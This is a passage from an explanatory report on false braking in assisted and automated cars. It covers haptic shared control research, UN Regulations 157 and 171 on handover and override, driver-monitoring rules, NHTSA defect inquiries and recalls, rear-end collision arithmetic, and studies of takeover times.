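Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree, and the system aims to turn the wheel 20 degrees for a bend while the driver holds it straight. The driver has to resist a torque of 2 newton metres. That is about 11 newtons at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius, slightly more than the weight of a litre of water.

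*Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) calls this stiffness the level of haptic authority. At a low level the driver feels a hint that is easy to ignore, while at a very high level the driver can hardly move the wheel. A designer can vary the level between situations. The same method works for speed, with an accelerator that pushes back against the driver's foot.

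In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), Flemisch, Adams and colleagues compared sharing control with a vehicle to riding a horse. The rider can direct the horse closely with a tight rein or let it find its own way with a loose one, and can take up the slack at any time. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes H-Mode, a prototype built on this comparison, and Conduct-by-Wire, an alternative in which the driver chooses a manoeuvre and the car carries it out.

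The comparison between driver-assistance systems and horses fits false braking fairly well, because horses shy at plastic bags and riders learn what frightens a particular horse. But riders learn this through months of practice with one animal, whereas a software update can change a car's braking behavior overnight.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) make the case more formally in *Haptic shared control*. Published design guidelines broadly agree that people should stay in continuous contact with an automated system and keep final authority over it. A steering wheel moved by both the driver and a motor maintains that contact, and limiting the motor's force lets the driver overrule it. Abbink and his colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence concerned short-term performance, with little on whether drivers come to depend on the help.

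### What drivers did in the simulator

Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested shared steering in *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012). They had 42 people drive through curves in a fixed-base simulator, and compared manual steering, shared steering and steering by the controller alone. With shared steering, drivers made 16% fewer steering reversals than they did unaided, and their largest deviation from the intended path fell by 11%.

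The controller alone reduced that deviation by 35%. Adding a human therefore made the steering less accurate in curves that the system could handle. The case for sharing control depends on situations where the system is wrong and the driver is right, and these results provide little evidence about those.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter examined the drawbacks more closely in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015). Each of 32 people drove five times in a simulator: once without guidance, once with each of two versions that acted only when the car strayed outside a half-metre band, once with continuous guidance, and once with continuous guidance at double strength. Near the end of each run, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

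All four kinds of guidance prevented deviations of more than 0.7 metres, and the continuous kinds kept the car closest to its path. But drivers who had used continuous guidance briefly steered worse after it stopped. Their steering forces also varied more, which suggests that the driver and the system sometimes steered against each other.

That struggle is worse when the system is mistaken. If the target in the earlier example is wrong by 20 degrees, the driver has to keep applying 11 newtons of force for as long as the error lasts, and relaxing lets the car drift towards the wrong path. Under traded control, the driver would push once and the system would give up control. Neither experiment tested false braking, and a simulator can't reproduce the danger from a lorry following close behind.

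### The staged handover in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes the other approach, in which only one party drives at a time and control passes between them in several steps. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit for these systems was 60 km/h in the first version and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, provided that cars going above 60 km/h can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

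The car must issue a takeover request in several kinds of situation:

- For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.
- For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem.
- A fault that keeps the system from meeting the regulation triggers a request at once.
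- So does a driver who unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

The request to take over starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops immediately. Within four seconds the car must escalate the warning and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug on the belt. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down but is not normally allowed to stop.

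If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows, aiming for no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops on the shoulder or in its lane. At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop at that rate, which takes about 19 seconds in total. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre without waiting. Once the car has stopped, the driver cannot use the system again until they restart the engine.

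Ten seconds is much longer than the second or two a driver has to correct false braking. But it doesn't help when the system misidentifies an object, such as the moon, with high confidence, because it then issues no takeover request.

### When the car may ignore the driver

A driver can also take over without a request. The table compares the rules with those for Level 2 cars, which have supervised driver assistance, in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

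| Driver's action | Level 3, Regulation 157 | Level 2, Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Overrides the steering if the push is strong and long enough | Overrides the steering, and must never need more than 50 newtons |
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides the speed control and triggers a takeover request | Overrides the speed control until the driver restarts it |
| Presses the accelerator | May override the speed control, and triggers a takeover request | Overrides the speed control if it demands more acceleration; the system then resumes |
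| Uses the off switch | Ends automated driving, with protection against accidental use | Works at any time |

In a Level 3 car, pressing a pedal doesn't switch the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise, if a driver nudged the brake while reading, nobody would be steering. The force needed to override the steering also depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention.

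The emergency exception matters most for false braking. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the collision risk has gone. Under the United Nations text, any braking above 5 metres per second squared is an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a Level 3 car mistakes a shadow for a stopped vehicle and brakes that hard. The driver looks up, sees an empty road and presses the accelerator. Because the software predicts a collision, it may disregard the pedal. The rule protects people from a startled driver's mistakes, but it can also prevent the driver from correcting a false alarm. From 130 km/h, the car could stop in about seven seconds. Manufacturers don't have to use this exception, and it would not apply to gentle slowing like Nelson's.

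The exception is also hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which says that the driver can override the system at any time. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The change wouldn't remove the conflict, because the car may delay deactivation too.

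Regulation 171 is much closer to the view that the driver should have final authority. The driver stays responsible throughout and must be able to control the system's actions, allowing for reaction time. Unless safety requires harder braking, any slowing must also be manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic. A Level 2 car that braked sharply for a billboard would not meet this standard, even though its software would have classified the braking as necessary for safety.

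### How a car judges whether the driver is ready

Handing over control in stages requires a way to tell whether the driver can take over. Cars mostly use steering-wheel sensors and a camera. The camera is usually near the steering column or mirror and uses infrared light so it can film the driver's face at night. Software locates the head, eyelids and pupils and estimates where the driver is looking.

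A torque sensor detects the small forces a hand puts on the wheel. It can miss a hand resting lightly, and drivers have fooled such sensors by hanging a weight on the rim. A capacitive sensor detects the electrical effect of a hand touching the rim, which is better evidence of contact but doesn't show whether the driver is awake.

Regulation 157 combines such signals into two separate tests. A driver is *available* if the car has detected at least two different signs of it in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If not, the car gives a warning, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds. A driver who shows these signs and then immediately falls asleep could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the request.

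A driver is *attentive* if the camera confirms that their gaze is mainly on the road or mirrors, or that their head movements are directed at driving. Someone reading a book is available but not attentive. During a takeover request, the car hands over control when the driver holds the wheel and is attentive, or when the driver overrides the system firmly enough. Grabbing the wheel alone doesn't end automated driving.

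The Level 2 rules are stricter because the driver is supposed to supervise the whole time. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, and must escalate the warning within another three. If that fails, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop within ten seconds of the escalation. A driver who never looks up could travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the stop begins. A separate warning for hands off the wheel starts after five seconds, though the car may delay it for up to five more if the driver is watching the road.

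A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, although manufacturers must have some way to deal with drivers who repeatedly glance up and down. UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere. Monitoring can rule out some unfit drivers, but a driver who passes its checks may not have understood the traffic.

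### The 2026 amendments

Countries loosened the Level 2 rules in June 2026 by adopting a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The amendments let a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. It may do so with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on other roads, including city streets.

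This changes the driver's part in decisions. The 2024 text distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver orders, manoeuvres that the car proposes and the driver confirms, and manoeuvres that the car starts after giving notice, where possible at least three seconds ahead. In the last kind, the car goes ahead unless the driver intervenes. A driver who doesn't want the car to overtake has to notice the message and respond in time, much like a driver whose car has started to slow because it misidentified the moon.

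During the negotiations, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The reply did not address whether such evidence existed. A further supplement, which went forward for a vote in November 2026, would let cars with older approvals omit hands-on warnings on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

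On 24 June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that they don't cover assisted systems, such as Nelson's. Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, and must monitor and report how the systems perform on the road. An official told the news agency AFP that the rules should take effect in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about one month after adoption. January is more likely, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

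### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offer a broader account of control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where few of the many people who wanted to require it could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for it.

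The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A driverless car could satisfy both conditions if it responded to the right things and someone at the company understood it and answered for it. A Level 2 car could fail both, even with an alert driver, if it braked for billboards and the owner didn't know it might.

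Nelson's car failed the tracking condition, at least briefly, because neither he nor Tesla's engineers had any reason to want a car to slow for the moon. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Tesla had told owners that the feature might detect lights that weren't there, and Nelson evidently understood what was happening, but a less observant owner might not have.

A green light is a harder case. Tesla's designers had a reason to make the car slow, since its software might have misread the colour, but a driver who could see the light had a reason to keep going. The two conditions do not settle whose reason should prevail. They are more useful for showing that nobody controls a car than for deciding between two people who both have a claim to control it.

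### The moon with a shared pedal

Supporters of shared control would want the car to show Nelson the light it had detected, slow gently and push lightly against his foot. He could then override the braking by pressing back slightly. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) explains that the display matters because, without mutual understanding, driver and car will misread each other's intentions and actions.

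If the car slowed at 1 metre per second squared for the first 1.5 seconds, it would lose about 3 mph before Nelson responded, instead of 10 mph at 3 metres per second squared. But at a real light, the gentler start would mean the car needed about 164 metres instead of 136 to stop from 64 mph, so its camera would have to identify lights from 28 metres further away.

Much of this existed in 2021. Nelson's screen showed the false light, and he could press the accelerator. The new part would be the force in the pedal, but people using cruise control usually wouldn't feel it because they take their foot off the accelerator. The first thing they noticed would be the car slowing, as it was for Nelson.

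A designer must also choose how strongly the pedal should resist the driver's foot. If the weight of a resting foot can press it, the driver could run a real red light by accident. A pedal that stiffens as the software's confidence rises would reduce that risk. But the moon looked like a light in every frame, so the software's confidence may have been high, which would have made the pedal hardest to press just when the driver needed to override the software.

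### When nobody is clearly in charge

Critics think partial control leaves people unsure who is doing what. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European road-safety group ETSC, says the new Level 2 rules create a grey zone where "the lines between assistance and automation are dangerously blurred". The driver may do almost nothing for long periods but remains fully responsible in law. Norway's representative also warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring assistance too close to automated driving.

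This criticism is strong against hands-off Level 2 systems but weaker against haptic shared control, which requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. UN regulators seem to partly share the concern. When a driver switches off a Level 3 system, Regulation 157 forbids the car from dropping automatically into a lower level of continuous assistance. The regulation allows some steering support to fade out gradually, but otherwise the driver regains full control at once rather than in stages.

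A different problem with haptic sharing is that when the driver and the system both push on one control, the result may be something neither wanted. In a bend, a compromise between 15 and 20 degrees of steering is harmless. But if the driver steers left around an obstacle while the system steers right with equal force, the car goes straight into it.

Braking has a similar problem. A car travelling at 30 mph can stop in about 11 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver doubts the alarm and shared control halves the braking, the car hits a pedestrian 11 metres away at 21 mph. In Nelson's case, where the car braked for the moon, half-braking would only have been an annoyance. When compromise is the worst option, a designer still has to decide whether the驾driver or the system has final authority, and Abbink and colleagues would give it to the driver.

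## How often cars brake for nothing, and what it costs

Each of the four views rests partly on an assumption about how common false braking is and how much harm it does. If false braking were very rare and harmless, who could cancel it would hardly matter. Much of the evidence comes from defect inquiries by NHTSA, the US regulator. These inquiries link automatic emergency braking (AEB) to dozens of alleged crashes, but the largest inquiry into cruise control found none.

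### The inquiry into 695,000 Teslas

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE22002, into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not AEB. In these cars AEB comes with a sound and a visual warning, so a driver who feels the car slow without either can be fairly sure that AEB is not the cause.

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. By then it had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731. After the agency removed duplicates, about 25,900 remained, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. The closing document also lists 3,547 unique vehicles but doesn't explain which reports they belong to. If they account for all of the reports, only about one car in 200 was involved, with an average of seven reports each.

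Drivers typically said that the car, travelling at highway speed, had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. The mildest case in that range, losing 10 mph in three seconds, takes a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking for a junction. The most severe, losing 20 mph in one second, takes 8.9 metres per second squared, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

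Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no crashes. It closed the inquiry without a recall, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and a steep fall in reports, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It also said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

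### What a count of complaints can show

Complaints are a poor guide to how often cars brake for nothing. If each of the 695,000 Teslas covered 12,000 miles a year, the 45 reports in 2024 would amount to one for every 185 million miles. The true rate must have been much higher, because only a small, unknown share of drivers report two seconds of false braking on a motorway to a government agency.

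That share also changes with publicity, as it did during the Tesla inquiry. The later decline in complaints may therefore overstate the improvement, since some owners will have got used to the problem or stopped using cruise control. But NHTSA received 215 complaints in the first seven weeks of 2022 and only 19 in all of 2025. Fading publicity probably can't explain all of a drop that large, and Tesla had changed the software in the meantime.

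Drivers can also be mistaken about what happened, since someone who saw no reason for the braking may have missed a real hazard.

NHTSA's questions to one manufacturer give a good idea of what complaints leave out. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler Trucks North America, which makes Freightliner trucks, the agency asks for the following details of each reported incident:

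- the truck's speed when the braking began and when it ended
- how long the braking lasted and how hard it was
- the traffic and any overpass, steel plate or debris on the road
- whether AEB or another system commanded the braking

It also asks about any design requirement for the rate of false alarms, including the *receiver operating characteristic curve*. This graph shows how many real hazards a system detects and how many false alarms it gives at each threshold. Finally, it asks whether a driver who is already pressing the accelerator must release it completely and press again to override AEB. If so, a trucker whose foot is on the accelerator when the braking starts would take longer to cancel it.

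The absence of crashes in the Tesla inquiry is more informative than the number of complaints. If the 25,900 reports were a random sample of false brakings, and every crash among them was known, finding none would make it unlikely that more than about one false braking in 8,600 leads to a crash. The reports are not a random sample, but people have more reason to complain after a crash than after a scare, so the result is somewhat more reassuring. But a driver hit from behind may tell only an insurer, who will probably blame the driver behind.

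According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking reports in an inquiry into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The agency found 10 crashes with four injuries, or about one crash per 760 reports. Some of that braking was presumably justified, so this is not a crash rate for false braking. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 to update their software.

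### Emergency braking linked to crashes

Honda's AEB, the Collision Mitigation Braking System, has a worse record. When NHTSA began looking into the CR-V and Accord in 2022, it had 278 complaints, six of them alleging a crash. By 2024, when it widened the inquiry to include cars up to the 2022 model year, it had 1,294 complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 an injury. Including reports from Honda, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related.

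Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A jury found for Honda in an eight-year class action over the same problem, and the company said the trial showed that the allegations did not reflect how the system commonly performs (Carscoops, *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*).

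Yet in July 2026 American Honda acknowledged in *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for technicians, that "software programming issues" may cause unexpected deceleration. Dealers can install the corrected software in about 20 minutes. In a notice to dealers, also titled *Product Update*, Blank (2026) said letters to owners would start going out in late August. The update covers the 2018–20 Accord and the 2017–19 CR-V, so it includes only the 2020 Accord among the 2020–22 cars that NHTSA added to its inquiry, which appears to be still open. The jury may have been right that most Hondas seldom brake falsely, but the bulletin makes it harder to blame the complaints on drivers' misunderstanding.

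NHTSA has similar inquiries into two other groups of cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports and three alleged crashes for the Honda Insight and Passport. A separate NHTSA document with the same title lists 187 reports and one crash for the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas.

For trucks, the main inquiry covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star vehicles. The first complaints ranged from a brief touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the lane, according to NHTSA. By October 2025 the agency had reviewed 347 reports, according to its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, although the document also lists zero people killed. It doesn't explain the discrepancy or say whether false braking caused the fatal crash. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short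 and slowed the truck by only 5 mph.

Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, but trucks of the same models and years fitted with a rival system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. Although buyers of the two systems may differ in where they drive and how readily they complain, the comparison suggests that much of the false braking comes from the system's design and is avoidable. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the inquiry was still active.

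Hyundai, one of two manufacturers that issued recalls over unexpected braking in 2026, recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company lists 376 reports, including four of vehicles rear-ended by others following closely, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai attributed the braking to cautious tuning of its camera software, which made the vehicles brake for objects ahead sooner than drivers expected. Some of these objects were real, so not every case was strictly false braking. Hyundai's engineers reproduced the problem twice in June 2025. The company first proposed a service campaign and decided on a recall only after hearing from NHTSA.

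Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026. Their radar software could lose its settings and mistake objects in the left lane for objects in the truck's path, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries. It estimated that 0.1% of the trucks, or about six, had the defect.

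The table compares the numbers of reports and alleged crashes.

| Vehicles | System | Reports | Crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Cruise control and Level 2 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (complaints to NHTSA only) | AEB | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 475 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | AEB | 187 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | AEB | 376 | 4 | 1.1 |
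| Freightliner and Western Star | AEB | 347 | 24 | 6.9 |

The last column overstates the chance that a false braking causes a crash, because most harmless ones are never reported. It also can't be used to rank manufacturers, because they may record different kinds of complaint. But differences in reporting alone can't easily explain the gap between Tesla and Honda. If the 1,182 complaints that NHTSA received about Teslas had alleged crashes as often as those about the CR-V and Accord, there would have been about 28 alleged crashes. One likely reason for the gap is that AEB can brake harder and for longer, while many of the Tesla drivers cancelled the slowing by pressing the accelerator.

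### What automatic braking prevents

False stops are only part of AEB's effect on safety. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2024) estimates that new cars that meet its standard will prevent 24,321 injuries and save at least 362 lives a year.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by NHTSA, estimates that among cars already on the road, AEB reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and pedestrian-detecting AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. A 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, found that AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

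Studies like these usually count crashes in which the car with AEB hits the one ahead, so they would miss any increase in cars being hit from behind after a false stop. A direct comparison of both kinds of crash would therefore be useful.

The Honda inquiry allows a rough comparison of the injuries AEB prevents with those it causes. The inquiry covers about 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. In 2019, rear-end crashes in the United States injured 574,000 people. If those injuries were spread evenly across the country's roughly 270 million cars and light trucks, the Hondas would account for about 6,400 a year. If AEB halved that number, it would prevent about 3,200 injuries a year. NHTSA found 93 injury incidents, over several years, that might be due to false braking. Even if the true number were ten times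 as high and they had all happened in one year, AEB would still have prevented more than three times as many injuries as it caused.

The comparison assumes that Honda's AEB works about as well as the average system and that injuries fall as much as crashes do. Only very large errors in those assumptions would reverse the result. An owner worried about false braking is therefore much safer getting the software updated than driving without AEB.

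### The danger from behind

Some safety calculations leave out the traffic behind the car. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) calculates how often an automated car would hit stationary objects. It says that, on its simplified single-lane road, false braking might make the car useless "but never unsafe". That is true in the paper's model, which counts only collisions with objects ahead and would therefore also rate a car that never moved as perfectly safe.

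In one of their examples, the car must have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If it also braked falsely every 8,000 km, and more than 8% of those stops led to a rear-end crash, those crashes alone would exceed the limit, however good the car was at avoiding objects ahead.

The risk to the driver behind depends mainly on how much speed the front car loses and how long the driver behind takes to respond. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the front one brakes. The driver behind copies the braking exactly, but after a delay. During the delay the rear car is still going faster than the front one, so the gap shrinks. By the time both cars are at the same speed again, the distance lost is:

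gap lost = speed lost × delay

If the car in front loses 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres and will barely notice. A driver half a second behind has less than 16 metres and loses almost two-thirds of it.

| Speed lost by the front car, from 70 mph | Gap lost | Share of a 2-second gap | Share of a 1-second gap | Share of a half-second gap |
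|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3 m | 5% | 11% | 21% |
| 15 mph | 10 m | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 32% | 64% | Collision |
| 70 mph (full stop) | 47 m | 75% | Collision | Collision |

The calculation fits the Tesla inquiry well. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a drop of 10 to 20 mph shortens the gap by 7 to 13 metres, so even someone following half a second behind would just avoid a crash. A distracted driver who took three seconds to respond to a 15 mph drop would lose 20 metres and hit the car in front. NHTSA found no such crash, which suggests that few people were both close behind and slow to respond when a Tesla braked.

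It also partly fits Daimler's account. When a truck slows by 5 mph, the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by only about 3 metres, so the 24 crashes probably involved longer braking, very close traffic or some other cause.

A heavy vehicle behind makes matters worse because it may not be able to brake as hard as the car in front. The extra distance lost is:

extra gap lost = (speed lost² ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ rear deceleration − 1 ÷ front deceleration)

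Suppose a car brakes falsely at 7.5 metres per second squared and loses 30 mph, and the lorry behind it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared. The lorry driver's 1.5-second delay shortens the gap by 20 metres, and the lorry's weaker brakes shorten it by another 6. At 65 mph, a lorry one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres, so the two vehicles would end up 3 metres apart.

An override can still help the driver behind after the car in front has lost a lot of speed. Suppose AEB brakes falsely at 7.5 metres per second squared from 70 mph and the driver cancels it after 1.5 seconds. The car has lost 25 mph, which shortens the gap behind it by about 17 metres. A driver following one second behind still has 14 metres left. If the car had continued to a full stop, that driver would have needed 47 metres and had only 31. The driver behind may brake harder than the car in front or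 change lanes, but a design that forbids the override depends on the driver behind doing one of these.

### How likely the hazard is to be real

Whether overriding is wise depends on how often the car's braking is justified. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) that even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. The same arithmetic applies to automatic braking.

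All the figures in the following example are invented. A car meets one real hazard that requires its help every 50,000 miles and catches 95% of them. It also brakes falsely every 5,000 miles. Over 50,000 miles, it therefore brakes 0.95 times for a real hazard and 10 times for nothing:

share of brakings that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%

A driver who has time to look at the road can do better. Suppose the road looks clear in 99% of false brakings but also in 10% of real ones, because a driver can overlook a pedestrian or a stopped car. When the road looks clear, there are 9.9 false brakings for every 0.095 real ones, so only about 1% are real. When the driver sees something ahead, about 90% are real.

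### When overriding pays

Even a 1% chance that a hazard is real may be too high to ignore if the hazard is a child. *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of leaving the response to a person with that of leaving it to a machine, based on how often each would be wrong and how serious each kind of error would be.

For the driver's choice, the calculation is short. As before, *H* is the harm from cancelling a braking that was needed, and *F* is the harm from letting the car brake for nothing. Overriding does less harm on average if:

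*H* ÷ *F* < false brakings ÷ real brakings

A driver with a clear view should override if cancelling necessary braking is less than about 104 times (9.9 ÷ 0.095) as bad as letting unnecessary braking continue. For a driver who hasn't looked, the limit is only about 10.5 times.

If a car loses 10 mph with nobody behind, *F* is little more than annoyance, and hitting a pedestrian could easily be thousands of times worse. The driver should let the car slow and keep looking, since waiting another second does almost no harm. Overriding becomes worthwhile when someone is close behind and *F* is a real risk of a crash.

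However, cruise control has a lower *H* than this suggests, because a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake can usually still brake, and AEB may still activate. A driver who cancels AEB itself shortly before an impact has no such chance to recover.

Hard braking affects both sides of the rule. It makes an unneeded stop more dangerous, but it is also more likely to come from AEB, which waits until a crash seems imminent. Suppose AEB brakes falsely only once every 50,000 miles and catches the same share of real hazards. Suppose also that in the dark the road looks clear in 60% of real cases instead of 10%. The limits for a driver who sees a clear road are then:

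| System and light | False brakings per 50,000 miles | Real brakings per 50,000 miles | Override if *H* ÷ *F* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, daylight | 9.9 | 0.095 | 104 |
| Cruise control, dark | 9.9 | 0.57 | 17 |
| AEB, daylight | 0.99 | 0.095 | 10 |
| AEB, dark | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.7 |

When AEB brakes by day on a road that looks clear, the driver should leave the brakes on if nobody is close behind and cancelling a needed braking is 20 times as bad as an unneeded stop. A lorry close behind might reduce that ratio to four, which is below the daytime limit of 10, so overriding becomes the better choice. At night the limit is 1.7, so the same lorry wouldn't justify overriding. A driver on an unlit road who sees nothing ahead should therefore normally let the car brake, even though the alarm is more likely to be false than real.

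The rule also depends on when the driver acts. *F* includes only the harm that an override can still prevent. If the car has already done most of its slowing, or the driver behind has already stopped safely, cancelling the braking gains little, but the risk of cancelling a needed stop may be as high as before.

Drivers don't know these rates for their own cars, but they often know something about the particular situation. Nelson could see that the supposed traffic light was the moon, which is much stronger evidence of a false alarm than a road that merely looks clear. Weedman knew that his car had braked for the same billboard before. In such cases, the odds of a false alarm can be far higher than the average in the table, though a real hazard can still appear at a familiar spot.

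A habit of overriding the brakes becomes more dangerous as the software improves. If an update cuts false braking under cruise control from once every 5,000 miles to once every 50,000, the daylight limit falls from 104 to about 10. If a driver who learned to press the accelerator at every unexplained slowdown kept doing so after the update, a much larger share of the slowdowns they cancelled would be necessary.

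## Whether drivers notice an error and act in time

Most of the calculations so far allow the driver about 1.5 seconds to respond and assume that the response is correct. How realistic that is depends on what the driver has to do. A takeover request alerts the driver to take control. If the car fails to respond to a stopped vehicle and gives no warning, the driver has to notice the error alone. Drivers can feel false braking, so it is hard to miss, but they then have to work out whether there is a good reason for it. That was easy to judge in Nelson's case. Researchers have studied takeover requests much more than false braking, so the best figures are for takeover requests, the situation least like his.

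### Answering a takeover request

Gold, Damböck and colleagues set the pattern for this research in *Take over!* (2013). They had 32 BMW employees do a visual task on a screen while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the car was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a tone and an icon told the driver to take over. Half the drivers got this warning 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and the rest got it 7 seconds before. A separate group drove the same road by hand, with no warning tone.

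| Average result | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with more time took about a second longer to act, and their manoeuvres were not reliably gentler. Both groups braked and swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving by hand. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which did no harm because the researchers had left the next lane empty. Three of the drivers with 5 seconds stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. To the driver behind, a needless stop is no different from false braking by the car. After exclusions, the results cover only 28 drivers of the automated car and 13 who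 drove by hand.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in one study braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, while drivers given a 60-second countdown in another took almost 20 seconds.

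The table gives the average differences between two conditions in the same study. The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
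| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

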